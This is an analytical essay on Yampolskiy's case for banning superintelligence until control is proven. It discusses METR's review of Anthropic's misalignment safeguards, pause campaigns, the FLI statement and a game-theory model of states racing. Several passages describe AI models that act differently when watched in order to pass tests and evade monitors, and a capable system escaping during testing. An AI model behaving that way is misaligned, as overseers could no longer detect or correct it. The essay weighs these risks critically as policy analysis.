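Asked how Sam Altman would answer him, Yampolskiy suggested, "We'll figure it out. We have AI helping us do research now." He meant this as a weak answer, but some evidence now supports it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

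This result is strong evidence against Yampolskiy's remark that safety research is stuck at filters and bans, but it does not refute his claim about superintelligence. The agents worked on failures that people already know how to measure, so they had a score to improve. Nobody has a comparable score for a hidden goal in a model smarter than its examiners, and success with small models may not carry over to much larger ones.

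The labs also reply that they never meant RLHF to be enough on its own. BlueDot notes that OpenAI has said it will need new techniques for models that exceed human intelligence. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's policy of "defense in depth", which combines several safeguards so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, told Scientific American's Tamlyn Hunt that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough".

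Layering safeguards can help a great deal. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that can tell when people are watching might use that ability to behave well in training, pass the tests and avoid suspicion from monitors. Yampolskiy warned in 2020 that safety mechanisms also add code and give attackers more targets. In September 2026, however, he told The Great Simplification that the labs were using confinement measures much like those he had once proposed, and that these gain time by making AI "safer, not safe".

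METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined how well the layers work at Anthropic, which had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that the public version leaves out, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

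The review contradicts Yampolskiy's statement a few weeks earlier that in "every single report" the model fails all its safety tests and the company releases it anyway. But it supports his more important claim that the labs lack a method they can rely on as models improve. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will not stay low for long without better safeguards.

Some employees think the labs have already reached that point. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report shows serious alarm among people who can see the models, but it does not replace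 published measurements of what those models do.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Yampolskiy had made much the same point in September, saying that developers used to test a system before deciding whether to release it, but that a sufficiently capable one could escape during the tests.

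## From a six-month pause to a ban until control is proved, 2024 to 2026

If even testing a system can be dangerous, its developers need to know it is safe before they build it. Yampolskiy made this demand to a general audience in July 2024, when he told the University of Louisville that nobody should develop general superintelligence until a company or scientist could prove they had "a safety mechanism that can scale to any level of intelligence".

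The March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, which would have ended on schedule even if nobody had learned anything. A conditional ban lasts until a stated condition is met, which could take a year or never happen. Yampolskiy seems to expect that it would never happen. According to UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), he wants developers to pause work on superintelligence until they have established controls and can assure its safety, "if that ever occurs". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a notice for one of his interviews, pairs the slogan "We Need to Pause Now!" with the claim that control is mathematically impossible.

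Yampolskiy still treats the question of whether AI can be controlled as open, at least in principle. When the university asked him in 2024 for the best-case scenario, he said it would be that he was completely wrong and people worked out control in time. A proof that AI can be controlled would presumably change his mind, although he argued in 2020 that nobody could produce one.

### The 99.9% estimate

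Press reports in 2024 said Yampolskiy put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%. VladTV's *Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview from June 2026, used the same figure in its headline. The 2024 reports referred to his appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where Fridman introduced him with a higher number, "99.99 and many more nines". When Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy gave an argument instead of a figure.

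Yampolskiy said that people would have to create the most complex software ever, get it right on the first try and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He said the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and a new credit card, but nobody recovers from extinction. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to one killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportionate to capability, so when today's models fail, they do limited harm only because their capabilities are limited. He would not guess how a superintelligence might kill everyone. He said squirrels plotting against people would never think of the methods that people could come up with.

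This explains how bad a failure could be, but calculating a probability of disaster also requires an estimate of how often such failures happen. A constant risk of about 6.7% a year makes disaster 99.9% likely over a century, while a tenth of that yearly risk makes it about 49% likely. Yampolskiy offers no measurement that favours either yearly figure. Most bugs are survivable, so "zero bugs" is a much stricter requirement than avoiding extinction.

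The estimate also combines the predictions that people will build superintelligence this century, that they will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. For the total to reach 99.9%, each would need a probability of about 99.97%. Yampolskiy's remark to Fridman that people might survive without control, "like animals in a zoo", casts doubt on the last step. If the first step were nearly certain, campaigning for a ban would be almost hopeless, yet he told the university that "we still have a great chance to do it right". The number makes more sense as an estimate of the risk that everyone dies *if* somebody builds superintelligence.

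Other researchers give much lower figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys and puts the typical median forecast for extinction at around 5%, though a large minority or more of researchers see at least a 10% chance of some catastrophe on that scale. The case for a ban doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's 99.9%, because a 5% chance of extinction would already be a good reason to demand strong evidence of safety. Defending the higher figure probably makes that demand look less reasonable than it is.

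### Narrow AI and slowing the companies down

Yampolskiy wants people to keep using narrow AI systems, which he thinks can provide most of AI's benefits. In 2024 he said that narrow tools were close to curing ageing. Narrow systems are also easier to test. Engineers can list the unusual situations that a self-driving car might meet and test how it handles them, but Yampolskiy told UofL News that general intelligence has no such "edge cases", which limits what testing can establish.

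It is less clear that narrow AI would deliver everything he promises. In the same answer about curing ageing, he looked forward to the wealth that "free labor, physical and cognitive" would bring. A machine that could do any cognitive job would be an AGI. Narrow systems could take over many jobs, but each job would need its own system, and none would replace a worker who moves between unfamiliar problems. Choosing narrow AI therefore means giving up some of the gains, though that may still be worthwhile.

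Yampolskiy suggested that members of the public who want to slow AI companies down vote for politicians who understand the technology. He also suggested that they cancel their subscriptions, because these help companies buy computing power, and avoid using the products, because users supply free training data. He welcomed "pointless government red tape" because it moves money from the computing budget to the legal budget.

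He gave students the opposite advice, saying that anyone who doesn't embrace generative AI will become obsolete because they will be competing with people who use it. He attributes much the same reasoning to the companies, which would each lose out by holding back alone and barely slow the others. A boycott needs many people to be effective, and his advice discouraged students, who are among the most likely to join one.

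Red tape is a doubtful tactic too. The richest companies can hire more lawyers, while smaller rivals may give up, so pointless rules could protect the leaders. Requiring companies to produce evidence of safety would also slow them down, and regulators would learn something from the evidence.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI, a protest movement, campaigns for something similar. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. After that, developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee AI safety. Meindertsma wants binding treaties, and cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals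 and the ban on blinding laser weapons as successful examples.

Yampolskiy's link to PauseAI looks fairly loose. In 2025, the group listed his appearance on Steven Bartlett's podcast among the things it had been watching. This shows that the campaigners follow his work, but not that he is a member or supports their plan in detail.

PauseAI and Yampolskiy both want developers to establish safety first, and both leave narrow AI alone. PauseAI would act earlier, because it would pause the most powerful general models of the day even if they were far from superintelligence. It also wants advanced AI to be under democratic control, which a technical proof of safety would not guarantee. The biggest difference is that PauseAI hopes its pause will end. If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can't be controlled, the agency PauseAI proposes could never approve one.

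One critic, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, objects that the movement copies climate campaigners without a scientific consensus behind it, and compares this to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. The criticism may well be right about persuading passers-by, but it is weaker as an objection to the policy, because if experts cannot agree whether a technology is safe, that is a reason to wait.

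Yampolskiy wrote a statement for ControlAI's campaign asking for "hard limits, now, on the development of recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that uses each improvement to its design to improve itself further. He argues that nobody can verify systems that rewrite their own code or predict systems more intelligent than people. ControlAI goes further and wants governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, repeated that call in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should not wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026).

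A limit on self-improvement could take effect sooner than a ban on superintelligence, because AI can help design its successor long before it outperforms everyone. The limit would also be difficult to write. The AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic in 2026 used skills that would be just as useful for making models more capable. A legislator would have to say how much help with AI research counts as self-improvement, and Yampolskiy's statement gives no threshold.

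PauseAI and ControlAI have since joined a much wider coalition by endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Future of Life Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and several religious organisations.

### Scientific consensus and proof

The best-known version of the conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

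Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names about two dozen signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Yampolskiy is not named, but he could still be one of the other 71,000.

Consensus is an easier condition to meet than proof. Tests and flight records have convinced scientists that aeroplanes are safe, although nobody has proved that no aeroplane will ever crash. Experts could reach a similar view about a superintelligence after years of success with weaker systems. Yampolskiy would object that the record covers only weaker systems. That is a fair objection, but a proof would also have gaps, because it would apply to a mathematical description that might not match the real machine. Experts would have to judge whether the description was accurate, so even a proof would need something like a consensus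 before governments could rely on it.

Yampolskiy's 2024 condition does not include public buy-in, which is a separate requirement. But he says that building superintelligence would be an unethical experiment on eight billion people, who cannot meaningfully consent because nobody can explain or predict what they would be consenting to. On that view, a favourable vote would mean very little until scientists understood the machine.

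In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, since people who don't support that approach may be undecided.

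The signatories do not all seem to want the same thing. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of advancing safely towards superintelligence, while the actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to pursue it. They can sign the same sentence because it leaves open how likely anyone is to meet the conditions.

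### Whether rival states would defect

Critics say a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, use game theory to ask when stopping would be in a state's own interest.

They imagine two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, in which case both states lose *C*.

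Suppose the rival pauses. A state does best to pause as well if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^−*B*)(1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *s* is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures technological uncertainty. When *σ* is high, racing has less effect on who wins.

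For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the boost is 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.6, so each state will stick to a joint pause if it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A similar formula gives how bad a state must consider catastrophe before it should pause even if its rival races.

| Evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
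|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust, and treaties and inspections could determine whether they race or pause.

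Agreement is harder between unequal states. If one has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, and the other values are as in the first row, the leader pauses and the laggard races when the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is likely to win anyway and has little reason to take risks, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance of winning. This partly supports the critics' fear that restraint by the United States would encourage China to speed up.

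The result is a good answer to the claim that states will *always* defect, and Roussel and colleagues don't claim much more than that. They say the room for a moratorium looks limited now but may be growing as governments and the public take the risk more seriously. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more countries.

The model assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that its superintelligence would then be perfectly safe. "Pausing" here means building superintelligence more slowly and carefully, which fits badly with Yampolskiy's position that there is no safe way to build it. A government that agreed with him would see nothing to gain from racing, but it would still have to worry about a rival that disagreed.

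### Surveillance, purpose and the cost of delay

A treaty also needs a way to catch cheats. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could start with a small number of buildings and leave ordinary computer users alone. This is the best reply to the charge that a ban requires mass surveillance, and it works well for a pause of a few years but less well for a permanent ban. As developers learn to do more with the same hardware, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities, and might eventually need to monitor equipment that many businesses own. The surveillance objection is therefore stronger against Yampolskiy, whose ban could last indefinitely, than against people who expect to solve the control problem.

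Governments also need better tools for checking compliance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States would keep its options open, partly by building technology to verify possible agreements. A government could start building this technology now without deciding whether it wants a ban.

Other critics ask what a pause would be for. Bengio would use it to work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people. Yampolskiy can't easily give the same answer, since he expects that work to fail. He does support more research into how neural networks work, and he is trying to find out which tools for control are possible even in theory. Such research might show that he is wrong. But if he is right, the purpose is just to avoid building AI that can't be controlled, which is enough to justify a ban but makes "pause"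 a misleading word for it.

The most serious moral objection to a pause is that a superintelligence could save people who would die during the delay. Yampolskiy accepts that the possible benefits are enormous, and writes in *Roman Yampolskiy*, a biographical page from the Future of Life Institute, that a superintelligence aligned with human values would be "the greatest invention ever made". About 60 million people die each year, and a very optimistic assumption is that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Even then, counting only the eight billion people now alive, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, as would any cures that narrow AI found in the meantime.

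The sum favours delay only if the delay makes superintelligence safer. A pause that researchers use well could easily reduce the risk by that much. A permanent ban is a different choice, because people would give up the benefits forever to avoid the risk. That is obviously right if the risk is close to 99.9%, but at 5%, people who expect to die of old age within a few decades might reasonably disagree with those who care most about future generations.

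### The proposals of autumn 2026

By September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British MP, had introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. World leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required "practical solutions". Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and sets no condition for ending the slowdown.

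On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can check whether a company follows its procedures but cannot show that the procedures would work on a superintelligence, and the companies can continue training during the audits.

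Some lab leaders wanted more. Amodei and Pachocki had already signed the July statement asking for the means to slow everyone down together. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

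Yampolskiy seems not to have responded publicly to these proposals, but none of them meets his condition. Only the two bills would stop the work he wants stopped, and they would do so without anyone having proved anything. Altman and Brockman come closest to his reasoning because they put the burden of proof on the builder at every step. But they ask only for safeguards adequate for the next level of capability, whereas Yampolskiy wants a mechanism that works at every level. Their test is more practical, since a lab could gather evidence one step at a time. It is also riskier, because safeguards that worked at one level might fail at the next, after the lab had already built the system.

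Their proposal also needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A legal ban would face the same difficulty, because an inspector would have to decide whether a system counted as a superintelligence before its developers finished building it.
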